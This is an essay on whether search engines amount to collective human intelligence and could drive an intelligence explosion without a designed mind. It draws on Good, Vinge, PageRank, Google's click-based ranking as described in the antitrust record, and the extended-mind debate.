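# Search engines as collective human intelligence, and whether an intelligence explosion needs a designed mind

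## What exactly is being claimed?

A search engine takes a few words from a user and returns a ranked list of web pages, or lately a written answer, made from what other people have published. The ranking depends partly on which pages people link to and which results earlier users clicked. Some writers therefore treat search as a case of collective intelligence, the ability of a group, with its tools, to solve problems. A few go further and hold that people and their networked tools already form an intelligence greater than any one person's, and that it grows through use. If they are right, an intelligence explosion, in which each gain in intelligence helps produce the next, could begin before anyone builds a machine designed to be intelligent.

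In *Artificial Intelligentsia*, the journalist James Fallows (2006) described an everyday search. He wanted to know who played the creepy man who tussles with Patrick Swayze on the subway in the film *Ghost*. He would once have wondered for hours or days, but a search engine gave him the name, Vincent Schiavelli, in seconds. Nobody at the search company had to know the film, because somebody had typed out a cast list, other people had written about the film, and still others had linked to those pages. Fallows compared such links to votes in a marketplace, each counting towards the relevance and plausibility of the page it points to.

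Clicks count as well, and the best evidence comes from inside Google. In Google's slide deck *Q4 Search All Hands* (2016), Eric Lehman, who worked on ranking, told colleagues, "We do not understand documents. We fake it." The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) published the deck among the exhibits in its antitrust case against the company. Lehman explained that Google's software mostly watched how people reacted to a document and rated it good or bad accordingly, though he called this account grossly simplified. Each searcher benefits from billions of earlier reactions and adds new ones for later searchers. A second internal deck, *Google is magical* (2017), describes the list of ten links as a question to the user (which result is best?) and the click as the user's answer.

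The crowd's contribution to web search is easiest to see by comparison with email search. A web search engine can expand a query with terms from other people's similar queries and use their clicks to rank the results. Email search has almost no such data because, as Bendersky, Metzler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Searching Personal Collections*, a mailbox's owner is usually the only person who ever opens the messages.

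AI summaries appear to draw on much the same people's work as standard search results, judging by the figures in Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew analysed 68,879 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025, of which 18% produced an AI summary. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit, whose content comes largely from the public, supplied 17% of the sources in standard results and 15% of those in the summaries. But summaries may reduce how often people click. Users clicked a standard result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, against 15% on pages without one. Summaries appear more often for long queries and questions, so they may not account for the whole gap. If clicks carry readers' judgments back into the ranking, fewer clicks give the search engine less information, though Google also logs other behaviour.

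### Three claims that travel together

All this describes how a product works. The larger conclusion comes from joining three claims:

1. The pooling claim: a search engine draws its power from the knowledge and judgments of many people.
2. The greater-intelligence claim: a person who uses a search engine thereby has, or becomes part of, an intelligence greater than an unaided human one.
3. The explosion claim: the loop between people and engine improves itself, so that an intelligence explosion can come, or has already come, without a designed mind.

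The pooling claim is well supported. Google's engineers put it more bluntly than most outsiders would, though they were talking to colleagues in 2016 and 2017. *Google is magical* also describes interaction with users as the most effective way of learning, rather than the only one.

A person using a search engine draws on the knowledge of many people, but it does not follow that the person has, or becomes part of, a greater intelligence. A reader in a good library also draws on the knowledge of thousands of people, and on the judgment of the librarians who chose and shelved the books, yet few would call the reader and the library a new mind. Whether the claim holds depends on what counts as having intelligence, and "has" can be read in at least two ways. On the modest view, search is intelligence amplification, meaning that better tools let a person do more while the person remains the thinker.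 On the bolder view, which philosophers call the extended mind, an outside object can be part of a person's mind if it plays the role that memory or thought would play. "Becomes part of" instead places the intelligence in the whole system, as the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen does with his "global brain" and the philosopher Nick Bostrom with his "collective superintelligence".

How plausible the explosion claim is depends largely on which of two feedback loops it refers to. In the small loop, people click on results, the clicks improve the ranking, and the better ranking draws more people to click. Google's slides are strong evidence that this loop exists. But it improves only the order of the results, and even a perfect ordering of everything people have written would contain only what people have written. It also depends on people having already responded to a document. Lehman told his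 colleagues that the fakery fails, and "we look stupid", when a document is new, recently changed or rarely shown. In the large loop, better search helps scientists and engineers work faster, and some of them build better computers and search engines, which speed up research again. This loop could in principle run away, but we can infer almost nothing about its strength from evidence for the small one.

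The strength of the feedback matters because a process can improve itself and still stall. Suppose one unit of improvement causes, on average, *k* further units. Those cause *k*² more, and the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … If *k* is 0.5, the total approaches 2. If *k* is 0.9, it approaches 10, which is a lot of improvement but not an explosion. The total has no limit once *k* reaches 1, and above 1 each round is larger than the one before. Showing that search helps people build better search establishes only that *k* is greater than 0, while the explosion claim requires *k* to stay above 1.

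One can consistently accept the pooling claim and reject the explosion claim. The pooling claim may even be a reason to reject the explosion claim, because if a search engine depends on human judgments, its supply of them grows only as fast as the number of people and the hours they spend online. One can also believe in the explosion and deny that any greater mind exists, since ordinary people with ever better tools might be enough to cause it.

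### Good's argument

The phrase "intelligence explosion" goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person and could design even better machines. Its successors could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), restates the core of the argument as each generation of machines creating more intelligent machines in turn.

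Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century, but none was. His guess that it would rely on vast artificial neural circuitry has held up better, since artificial neural networks underlie today's leading AI systems.

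Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion, but that doesn't follow from the fact that a machine can design a better one. The second improvement may be smaller than the first or take longer. If each improvement is harder to make than the last, the machines may keep getting better, but by less and less. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a designed machine to come first, described an intelligence explosion as "cognitive reinvestment" and treated its growth rate as an open problem.

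The argument requires a designer that its own designs can improve, but that designer need not be a machine. A human brain has so far failed this test, because clever people do not know how to design cleverer brains. A team of people with computers passes in part, because it can design better computers and so become a better team. Those who think the explosion needs no designed mind rely on this point. They include the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who wanted to use better tools to build better tools, and the writer Tim Tyler, who holds that the process is already under way. But this version of the argument is weaker than Good's in one respect, because the people on the team stay much as they were. If their share of the work comes to limit progress, better computers will help less and less.

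### Vinge's four routes

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence, after which progress would speed up beyond our ability to foresee it. He listed four ways such intelligence might arise. Researchers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as superhuman entities. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users would reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

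Only the first of these is a designed mind. The other three build on people, whom nobody designed. Vinge classed networks and interfaces as intelligence amplification, and thought it very likely "a much easier road to the achievement of superhumanity than pure AI". He reasoned that the hardest development problems are already solved in humans, so it should be easier to build up from what we are than to work out what we are and then build machines that are all of that. He thought a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He recommended several projects to researchers, including the internet as a combined human and machine tool, which he judged to be progressing fastest.

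One weakness of the network route is that Vinge never says what it would mean for a network to wake up, or how anyone would tell. He offers only an analogy, the biologist Lynn Margulis's picture of the biosphere as a data processor, repeated a million times faster with people as its parts. This can suggest a hypothesis but not test it. Vinge also sets a higher bar by distinguishing "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He doubted that speed alone would produce the strong form, since a dog's mind running for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. A search engine plainly helps people find things faster, but that doesn't show that it gives them thoughts they could not otherwise have had.

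Vinge kept the routes separate in later years. The notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* list Good's paper under the success of AI research and have a separate entry for an internet that itself attains life and intelligence. The list in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) drops biology and adds finely distributed networks of sensors and processors. There he stressed that the developments were happening together and affecting one another. He also kept his earlier dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

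### An older hope

Long before search engines existed, people wanted a tool that would give everyone access to what humanity knows. In *World Brain*, the novelist H. G. Wells (1937) proposed a Permanent World Encyclopaedia, which would index all human knowledge and store the documents on microfilm. Many workers would keep it up to date. He called it a "complete planetary memory for all mankind" and, because copies could be kept in Peru, China and Iceland at once, a new "all-human cerebrum". In the preface to the book of the same name, *World Brain* (1938), his purpose is political. He wanted "a widespread world intelligence conscious of itself" in place of dictators, and he thought editors and teachers would have to build it deliberately because it would not emerge on its own.

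Vannevar Bush, who directed American scientific research during the Second World War, wanted to help individual scholars cope with research that was piling up faster than anyone could consult it. He noted that Mendel's laws of heredity had gone unused for a generation because the paper describing them did not reach the few people able to extend it. In *As We May Think*, Bush (1945) imagined the memex, a desk full of microfilm that would serve as an "enlarged intimate supplement" to its owner's memory. The owner could link any two items and chain the links into a trail. In Bush's example, a man studying why the Turkish bow beat the English longbow builds a trail through histories and textbooks on elasticity, and years later copies it for a friend, who adds it to his own memex. Bush foresaw a profession of "trail blazers" who would make such trails for others. Web links do something similar.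 Clicks differ because the people who leave them are usually not trying to help anyone.

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures into comparable form. He was his only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, used this record to propose a division of labour in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He also pictured "thinking centers", part library and part computer, connected by wide-band lines into a network. Two years later he became the first director of the Pentagon office that later funded the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R.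 Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, argues that his idea of a network of thinking centers helped create the conditions for the Arpanet.

### What "designed" can mean

People who disagree over whether greater-than-human intelligence must be a designed system are often answering different questions. One is whether somebody builds the intelligence on purpose or it emerges from many people and tools interacting. Another is whether it is one agent or many. A third is whether it consists of machines alone or of machines and people together. The answers vary independently in the proposals so far.

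| Proposal | Built or emergent? | One or many? | Machine or mixture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine | Built | One, then its successors | Machine |
| Network that wakes up with its users | Emergent | Many, perhaps acting as one | Mixture |
| Person with a very close interface | Built tool, unbuilt person | Many | Mixture |
| World encyclopaedia | Built | One institution, many workers | Mixture |
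| Web search | Built software, emergent content | One service, many contributors | Mixture |

Web search is an awkward example to use as proof that intelligence doesn't need design. Nobody planned what hundreds of millions of people would write and click, but Google's staff did plan to collect it. In 2016 Lehman, who worked on the search system, told his colleagues that serving users was not enough and that they also had to design interactions the company could learn from. He believed that learning from users was the key to truly understanding language, and that if Google succeeded, it could transfer the technology to many other applications.

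"One or many" is just as easy to misread. A single company can run a service whose abilities come from many people, and a machine designed by one team can run in thousands of copies. Yudkowsky therefore treats whether an intelligence explosion would be local or distributed as a separate question from whether anyone designed the intelligence.

The balance between people and machines in a mixed system can shift. Vinge remarked in 2010 that the human side of the network could never exceed a few billion people, while the machine side had far more room to grow, so a system that starts out mostly human may not stay that way. Licklider had already conceded that machines alone might dominate thinking in the distant future. He claimed only the period before that for his human-computer partnership, and put it at perhaps 15 years, though it "may be 10 or 500".

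## How does a search engine turn many people's judgments into an answer?

Web search divides work between people and machines, as Licklider hoped, but most of the people do not know they are taking part. Software turns their pages, links and clicks into a ranked list in five steps: crawling, indexing, matching, ranking and learning from use.

The fullest early description of Google's search engine is *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), in which its founders, Brin and Page, explained how their Stanford prototype worked. Google later became far more secretive, and much of what outsiders know about the current system comes from documents and testimony in the antitrust case *United States v. Google*. In August 2024 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The court's *Memorandum Opinion*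 (2025) set out the remedies and explained a good deal about how ranking works.

### Finding the candidates

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages by following links from one to the next. Brin and Page's crawler fetched 26 million pages in about nine days. Google now crawls trillions of pages and discards many as spam or duplicates. The District Court found that Google also uses records of people's past searches and clicks to decide which pages to crawl and how often.

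The engine organises the pages its crawler collects into an inverted index, which lists the pages that contain each word, like the index of a book. To answer the query "Turkish bow", the engine looks up two lists and keeps the pages that appear in both, without reading the rest of the web. Brin and Page also stored the position, size and capitalisation of each word. They associated the words of each link with the page it points to, since other people often describe a page better than its author does. When they searched their prototype for "bill clinton", the top result was a page the crawler had never downloaded, which the engine had found purely from the wording of other people's links.

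Search engines used to match a query to pages that contained its words. Google now rewrites the query first, for instance by expanding "umass" to "University of Massachusetts". That example comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), the notes of a conversation between Google's vice president of search and the company's expert witness. Nayak also described RankEmbed, a model that converts queries and pages into lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a page can match a query without sharing its words.

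### PageRank

Thousands of pages may match, but Brin and Page observed that people look at only the first few tens of results. Counting words is a poor way to choose those few. A major search engine of the time had answered the query "Bill Clinton" with a page that held nothing but a three-word insult and a photograph. Brin and Page's solution was to treat links like citations in academic papers, and to give more weight to a link from a page that is itself well cited. They called the resulting score PageRank. In its usual modern form, the score of a page *p* is:

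PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ PR(*q*)/*L*(*q*)

The sum runs over every page *q* that links to *p*. *L*(*q*) is the number of links on *q*, *N* is the number of pages, and *d* is a "damping factor", usually 0.85. At that value, a page passes on 85% of its score, divided equally among the pages it links to. Every page also gets a small amount, (1 − *d*)/*N*, even if no page links to it.

Brin and Page offered a more intuitive picture of a "random surfer", who keeps clicking on links at random but sometimes gets bored and jumps to a random page. With the formula above, the surfer follows a link 85% of the time and jumps the other 15%. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there. (The 1998 paper leaves out the division by *N*, so its scores add up to the number of pages and not, as it states, to one. It also describes *d* as the chance of getting bored, when in the formula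 *d* is the chance of carrying on.)

Suppose the whole web has four pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, C links to A, and D links to C. The definition is circular because the scores depend on one another, so the computer starts by giving every page the same score. It then applies the formula to all four and feeds the results back in until they stop changing.

| Page | Links to it from | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final |
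|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.521 | 0.291 | 0.373 |
| B | A | 0.250 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.259 | 0.196 |
| C | A, B, D | 0.250 | 0.569 | 0.298 | 0.413 | 0.394 |
| D | none | 0.250 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

C ranks first because three pages link to it. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores almost twice as much. A's link comes from C, the highest-scoring page. C links only to A, so it passes on 0.85 × 0.394, or about 0.335. B's link comes from A, which scores nearly as high as C but links to two pages, so B receives only 0.85 × 0.373 ÷ 2, or about 0.158. D's link adds only 0.032 to C's score, less than a tenth of what C's link adds to A's.

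Each author in this example decided only what to link to from their own pages, and those decisions produced a ranking of the whole web without anyone comparing A with B. This is the strongest argument for calling search a form of collective intelligence. But Brin and Page chose the rule that combines the decisions and the value of *d*. If *d* were 0.5, the order would stay the same, but D's score would more than triple, to 0.125.

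Google has always combined PageRank with other signals. The prototype also gave extra weight to words in titles, links and large type, and to query words that appeared close together. Repeating a query word raised a page's score only up to a certain number of occurrences. Nayak said Google now uses more than 100 raw signals, and that PageRank is one input to a broader measure of page quality.

### Learning from use

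Brin and Page's prototype learned very little from its users. A few trusted people could rate the results, and Brin and Page checked each change to the ranking against the saved ratings. They also wanted records of ordinary searches. Google now has the world's largest collection of these, but at the time they were very difficult to get because the companies that held them considered them commercially valuable.

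A Google slide reproduced in Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits* divides the evidence about a page into what the document says about itself, what the web says about it and what users say about it. Users "say" things through their actions. A click suggests that a result looked promising. If the user returns to the results within seconds, the page probably disappointed them, while a long stay suggests that it satisfied them. A new query is also evidence. If many people search for "jaguar", click on nothing and then search for "jaguar top speed animal", some people who search for "jaguar" evidently want the cat, not the car. All these signs are ambiguous. For example, someone who returns quickly may have found the phone number they needed.

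The best-known system that uses such evidence is Navboost, which counts how often people clicked on each page for each query over the past 13 months, with separate counts for different locations and types of device. Eric Lehman, the engineer who admitted in his slides to faking an understanding of documents, testified that one could think of it as "just a giant table". It records which results people chose, but not why. The table is no help with a query that nobody has typed before, but RankEmbed can help because it learns general patterns from a sample of searches and from scores that human raters give to results.

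In one internal document, which the court quotes, Google's staff call clicks "crystal-clear user feedback". But *Ranking for Research*, a 2018 Google presentation, describes the link between users' behaviour and the quality of results as "tenuous" and warns that it takes a lot of traffic to draw conclusions. The two descriptions are compatible if Google can learn a lot from the average of a million clicks, though little from any one of them.

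Averaging does not remove a bias that all the clicks share, though. People look at the top of the list first and trust what they find there. Nayak recalled an early signal that compared how often people clicked on a link with how often Google showed it. For the query "currency conversion", a reasonable link in first place might get more clicks than a better one in second place, just because it was first. A ranking that relied on this signal would have kept that link on top, where it would have continued to get clicks. A Google engineer noticed the problem and changed the calculation to account for position.

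Such corrections estimate how many people saw each link. Suppose Google shows a list 100 times, and the top link gets 30 clicks while the fourth gets 10. If everyone sees the top link but only a quarter of users see the fourth, then 40% of the people who saw the fourth link clicked it, compared with 30% for the top link, so the fourth may deserve to move up. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (Ai, 2026) traces the method to eye-tracking studies, which revealed the bias, and to later models that separate a page's relevance from its position. The method works only if the estimates of how many people saw each link are right, and it cannot help a page so far down that nobody sees it.

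### How much difference do users make?

Google's staff thought the difference was large. An internal document quoted in the court's opinion calls feedback from users "perhaps the central way that web ranking has improved". *Google’s Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market*, which sets out the case against the company, quotes another internal document: "Navboost has single-handedly given us the quality lead we have over Yahoo."

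The District Court largely agreed. People enter nine times as many queries on Google as on all its rivals combined, and Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much data as Navboost uses. Google's advantage is greatest for rare queries. In one analysis of 3.7 million different phrases that people searched for on Google or Bing in one week, 93% appeared only on Google. Rare queries make up about a third of Google's traffic and 90% of its distinct queries. A small search engine may receive such a query only once and have no earlier searches to learn from. OpenAI hoped to answer 80% of queries with the search index it has been building for ChatGPT. An OpenAI witness testified that the remaining 20% are much harder, partly because the company may not know that the right obscure page exists.

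The effect appears smaller when measured. The court cites the Allcott study, which estimated that giving Bing Google's data on rare queries would raise the share of Bing's desktop users who click on a result from 23.5% to 24.8%. In an exercise it describes as more speculative, the study puts the resulting change in market share at about one percent. The judge noted that the study left out mobile phones, where Bing is much weaker and might gain more. Smaller search engines might also gain more than Bing.

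These estimates bear on the small loop between clicks and ranking. If a huge increase in data would win Bing only about one percent of the market, those new users would bring in little further data, and the multiplier *k* for that loop is far below 1. The court describes a "dazzling flywheel of queries and quality", and the effect is real for Google's rivals, but it is about one company pulling ahead of others. Google could take all of Bing's users without people as a whole finding things any better.

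Other evidence also suggests that the returns diminish. Google trained RankEmbed on a hundredth of the data it had used for earlier ranking models and got better results. Nayak reported that the company's machine-learning models have needed less and less data, in some cases only 60 or 90 days of it. But the court concluded that nobody has established where returns start to diminish, or that extra data ever becomes worthless. When a lawyer asked an expert witness whether doubling Microsoft's data would substantially improve its search, the witness had seen no experiment that could settle this, according to a trial transcript from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023).

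The remedies might supply that experiment. The court ordered Google to give qualified competitors part of its click and query data, but not the signals or models its engineers built from that data. In May 2026 the sharing was still months away, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Both sides have appealed, and the appeals court had not scheduled oral argument as of 21 October 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026).

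### What the aggregation loses

PageRank treats a link that ridicules a page the same as a link that recommends it. Clicks likewise record what people chose, not whether it was true. Nayak recalled reports that Google's top result for the query "did the Holocaust occur" was a page by a Holocaust denier. Google's engineers knew something that the aggregated judgments did not contain, so they changed the ranking to put reliable pages first.

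Links, as well as position, reinforce a page's popularity. A page near the top of the results gets more readers, some of whom link to it, and those links help keep it near the top. A new page has no links or clicks, however good it is. It is hard to judge from the court record how strong this effect is across the web, because Nayak's anecdote concerns a single signal that Google's engineers caught and corrected.

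People can also deceive the system with link spam, which means creating links only to raise a page's score. If ten empty pages that link only to D join the four-page web, D's score rises from 0.038 to 0.102 and B's falls from 0.196 to 0.140, although no reader thinks any better of D. Brin and Page were already complaining in 1998 about companies that manipulated search engines for profit, but they believed that misleading the system would become "nearly impossible" if the bored surfer always restarted from one trusted page instead of a random one. In the example, if the surfer always restarts at A, D and the ten new pages all score zero, because no chain of links leads from A to any of them.

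Google seems to have adopted something similar. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), the notes of another conversation with Google's expert witness, Kim describes PageRank as a measure of distance "from a known good source". The drawback of this defence is that somebody must now decide which sources are good, a decision the original PageRank left to everyone who made a link.

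It did not end the manipulation either. Kim started Google's page quality team about 17 years before the call, when "content farms" were paying students 50 cents an article to write thousands of articles on every topic. The farms worked out what people would search for and produced something that would rank, with advertisements beside it, without needing to fake anyone's reaction. Kim added that people still complain about page quality and that AI is making it worse. Clicks are also easy to manipulate, which Nayak gave as one reason Google does not simply rank pages by how many clicks it expects them to get.

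Secrecy is therefore part of the design. *Ranking for Research* calls attempts to manipulate the results "continuous, sophisticated, and well-funded" and tells staff to discuss the use of clicks only with colleagues who need to know. Google makes a similar argument in its appeal, objecting that sharing the data would let spammers reverse-engineer some of its algorithms, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals*. Google has a commercial interest in saying so, but the presentation gave staff the same warning about spammers in 2018, two years before the government sued.

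Honest publishers also adapt to Google. When people began to search on their phones, Google told website developers that it would favour pages designed for small screens, and gave them tools to make pages load faster. Google therefore partly shapes the web it indexes, and an author's choices about what to write and how to present it are no longer independent evidence of what readers value.

### Whose judgment is it?

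Google today has many rules. Kim told the expert witness that engineers had crafted almost every signal by hand. They study the data, fit a curve and choose a threshold, such as the point at which further links should stop counting for much. For most signals they also run a regression, a statistical fit, on page content, clicks and raters' scores. Kim explained that Google prefers signals its engineers can understand, because when something breaks they know what to fix. This differs from the description in an undated essay in Communications of the ACM, which calls Google an "external brain" that has grown out of the chaos of the internet, with "no system of rules, no encoding of experts, no logical reasoning". The essay is right that no programmer had to enter the facts about mitochondria that its author went looking for.

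Google also maintains the Knowledge Graph, a database of five billion people, places and things with 500 billion connections among them. Thousands of employees and contractors help process its contents, and clicks contribute little to building it.

| Step | What the public supplies | What the company adds |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Pages and links | Crawlers, schedules, spam scores |
| Indexing | Words, including the words of links | Rules for what to store and what to drop |
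| Matching | Queries, in people's own wording | Query rewriting, language models |
| Ranking | Links and clicks | Curves, thresholds, quality measures, raters' scores |
| Learning from use | Clicks, returns, new queries | Decisions about what to record, corrections for bias |

No single percentage would describe the division between the two columns, and the witnesses had reasons to favor one or the other. Lehman was trying to persuade colleagues that learning from users mattered. Kim and Nayak were briefing Google's own expert while the company was resisting orders to share its data, and presenting ranking as the work of its engineers helped Google's case. The court took a middle position, treating raw clicks and queries as something Google had gained from the size of its audience but protecting the more elaborate signals as products of engineering, even where they ultimately drew on user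 data.

Even the public's contribution depends on design, because designers decide which judgments users can make. Google's presentation *Google is magical* argues that the plain list of ten links, which people mocked for years, "made the search results great", because a click on one of ten titles is easy to interpret. It also criticises an information card about fleas with a button for more about fleas. Users could not tell what more they would get, so Google learned very little from their taps. Any description of Google as a global brain has to account for these design choices too.

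Language models are changing the division again. Google first used them for a few signals, and its engineers broke the output of one, DeepRank, into parts that resembled the older hand-made signals so that they could still understand it. By January 2025 the company was rethinking its whole search system "from the ground-up", according to the notes on Nayak's call, with language models in a more prominent role. Google considered training its basic Gemini models on search data but, despite Lehman's hopes for learning from users, decided that the benefits did not justify the cost. Those models learned mainly from text that people had published, so human judgment still enters the system, but more of it now comes from what people write and less from how they react to results. Ai observes that a model now often reads the retrieved pages before a person does, or instead of one.

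## Does a search engine make its user more intelligent?

In 2008 readers of the blog Overcoming Bias argued about what would happen if someone took an IQ test with a phone hidden in a pocket. They were commenting on *Friendly Teams*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson about whether a small group could get far ahead of everyone else by using its tools to improve its tools. One reader, whom another called Tim (probably the writer Tim Tyler), imagined a phone link to a workshop of hired test-solvers in India. He thought the score would probably be impressive, especially compared with a caveman's, and asked what grounds anyone had for denying that such aids had already enormously improved human intelligence.

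Another reader answered that it depends on the test. Help by phone would work for the vocabulary and simple arithmetic in a Wechsler-style IQ test, but not for Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker has to find the rule that completes a grid of patterns. Many of the answers are not online, so Google would not help, and a roomful of helpers could only guess unless one of them was clever enough to solve the puzzle. In that case, the reader wrote, "all that's been done is test a different person".

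The two readers had different abilities in mind. People can know more (recall more facts without help), perform better (give better answers with the help of their tools), or reason better (work out answers that nobody has given them). A vocabulary question hardly distinguishes these abilities, since anyone who finds the definition has the answer. An unpublished matrix problem does distinguish them, because the phone raises the score only if somebody at the other end can reason, and the call doesn't improve the test-taker's own reasoning.

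When someone objected that Tim was comparing one human with a team, he replied that the rules were the same for the caveman, who also had an hour to complete and hand in the test. That is a fair way to measure performance, and an employer who needs a report by noon may care only about that. But the score then measures the whole arrangement, including the workshop in India.

The legal scholar Tim Wu, whom The New Atlantis quotes, proposed a similar test. A time traveller from 1914 questions a woman behind a curtain, who is an ordinary person with a phone and an internet connection. She connects seemingly random concepts, and gives complex theoretical answers when he asks how God can be both good and omnipotent. He concludes that humanity has become superintelligent. But theologians had argued over that question for centuries before 1914, and a good library would have served her almost as well,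 though more slowly. To find out whether she reasons better than his contemporaries, the traveller would have to ask her something that nobody had written about.

A phone in 2026 can also access AI models that work out new answers. A test-taker could photograph the matrix and might well get the right solution back. The objection from 2008 would still apply, because the examiner would be testing the model. But the objection assumes that the phone is not part of the person, which some philosophers deny.

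### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind* (1998), start from the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about a second in the imagination but only about 0.3 seconds on the screen, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if an implant in the player's brain turned the shape, we would call the turning part of the player's thinking, and that we should say the same when a computer outside the skull does it.

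Clark and Chalmers then move from thinking to believing, which the philosopher Brie Gertler considers the more contentious part of the argument. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If Otto had a twin with an identical brain who had written "51st Street" by mistake, the twin would walk to 51st Street. The two men would have different beliefs because their notebooks differed.

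In 1998 Clark and Chalmers argued that four features make Otto's case clear. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it might be relevant, he can get at the information easily, he automatically accepts what he finds, and each entry is there because he consciously accepted it at some time in the past. They thought the internet was "likely to fail on multiple counts", except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting, but that some of a user's own computer files might pass.

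| Condition | Otto's notebook | A user's own saved notes | The web, through a search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person rarely acts without consulting it | Yes | For some matters | For some people and some matters |
| The information is easy to get at | Yes | Usually | Usually for common questions, less often for rare ones |
| The person accepts it automatically | Yes | Usually | Sometimes, and not always wisely |
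| The person accepted it earlier, which is why it is there | Yes | Yes | Seldom |

Phones have made the web almost as easy to carry as a notebook, but Clark and Chalmers say that information counts less clearly as part of what people believe if they sometimes answer a relevant question with "I don't know" instead of looking it up. Ease of access is also a matter of degree. Clark and Chalmers imagine Lucy, who has a slow link to her own memory, and say she believes whatever she can recall. They are reluctant to say so only if she has to struggle to remember and sometimes fails. Looking up a film actor is like Lucy's slow remembering, while trying query after query to find an obscure page is more like the struggle.

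Under the requirement of automatic acceptance, a user who believes whatever comes first in the list is closer to having an extended mind than one who compares three sources, yet few people would call the credulous user more intelligent. Otto can safely trust his notebook because he wrote it, but a searcher reads what strangers wrote, and some of them are mistaken or lying.

The last condition is the hardest for search to meet, because people usually search for things they have never known. Clark and Chalmers call this condition arguable, but it is hard to give up. James Fallows searched for the actor who played the man on the subway in *Ghost* because he did not know who it was. Without the condition, we might have to say he had believed all along that it was Vincent Schiavelli, since the answer was within easy reach and he was ready to accept it.

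A search engine is more plausibly like the Tetris button. Someone who rewords a query after seeing the wrong kind of page has used the results to work out what to ask next. After a long session, any sensible explanation of where the person ended up would have to include the engine. This supports the view that the searcher's thinking extends to the engine, though it doesn't make everything on the web one of the searcher's beliefs.

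Even if Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto, extending a mind need not improve it. Otto uses his notebook to reach the same museum that Inga reaches from memory, and Clark and Chalmers argue only that the two are on a par. To show greater intelligence, one needs evidence that a person with the tool can do more than an unaided person, and at more than looking things up.

### Part of the mind, or a help to it?

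The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa accuse defenders of the extended mind of mistaking a cause of thinking for a part of it. A tool can affect someone's thoughts at every moment without doing any thinking. They joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also argue that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas ink means something only because people have agreed how to read it. Clark replies that a thinking system may need some parts that have meaning of their own, but not every part must.

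The joke is a little unfair, since Clark and Chalmers attribute the thinking to the mathematician and pencil together. But the worry behind it is more serious for search engines than for notebooks. If influencing a user's thinking were enough to be part of the user's mind, the millions of strangers who wrote the pages and clicked on the results would be part of it too. Clark and Chalmers accept that one person can be part of another's mind, but they require a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility, something like a regular customer's relationship with a waiter who remembers their favourite meals. A searcher has no such relationship with whoever wrote a cast list.

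The main alternative is embedded cognition. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, supporters of this view deny that anything in the environment is literally part of someone's mind. For them, the web supports thinking that goes on in the person. Both theories are compatible with the same IQ test score, so Tim's experiment could not show which is right. Whether we say that the person's mind has grown or that the person has better help, we still need to find out what people can do with and without a search engine.

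Both theories usually put the human at the centre. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* (2017) challenges this by proposing "human-extended machine cognition", in which people online become part of a machine's thinking. Google's use of clicks to judge pages it could not understand may be an example.

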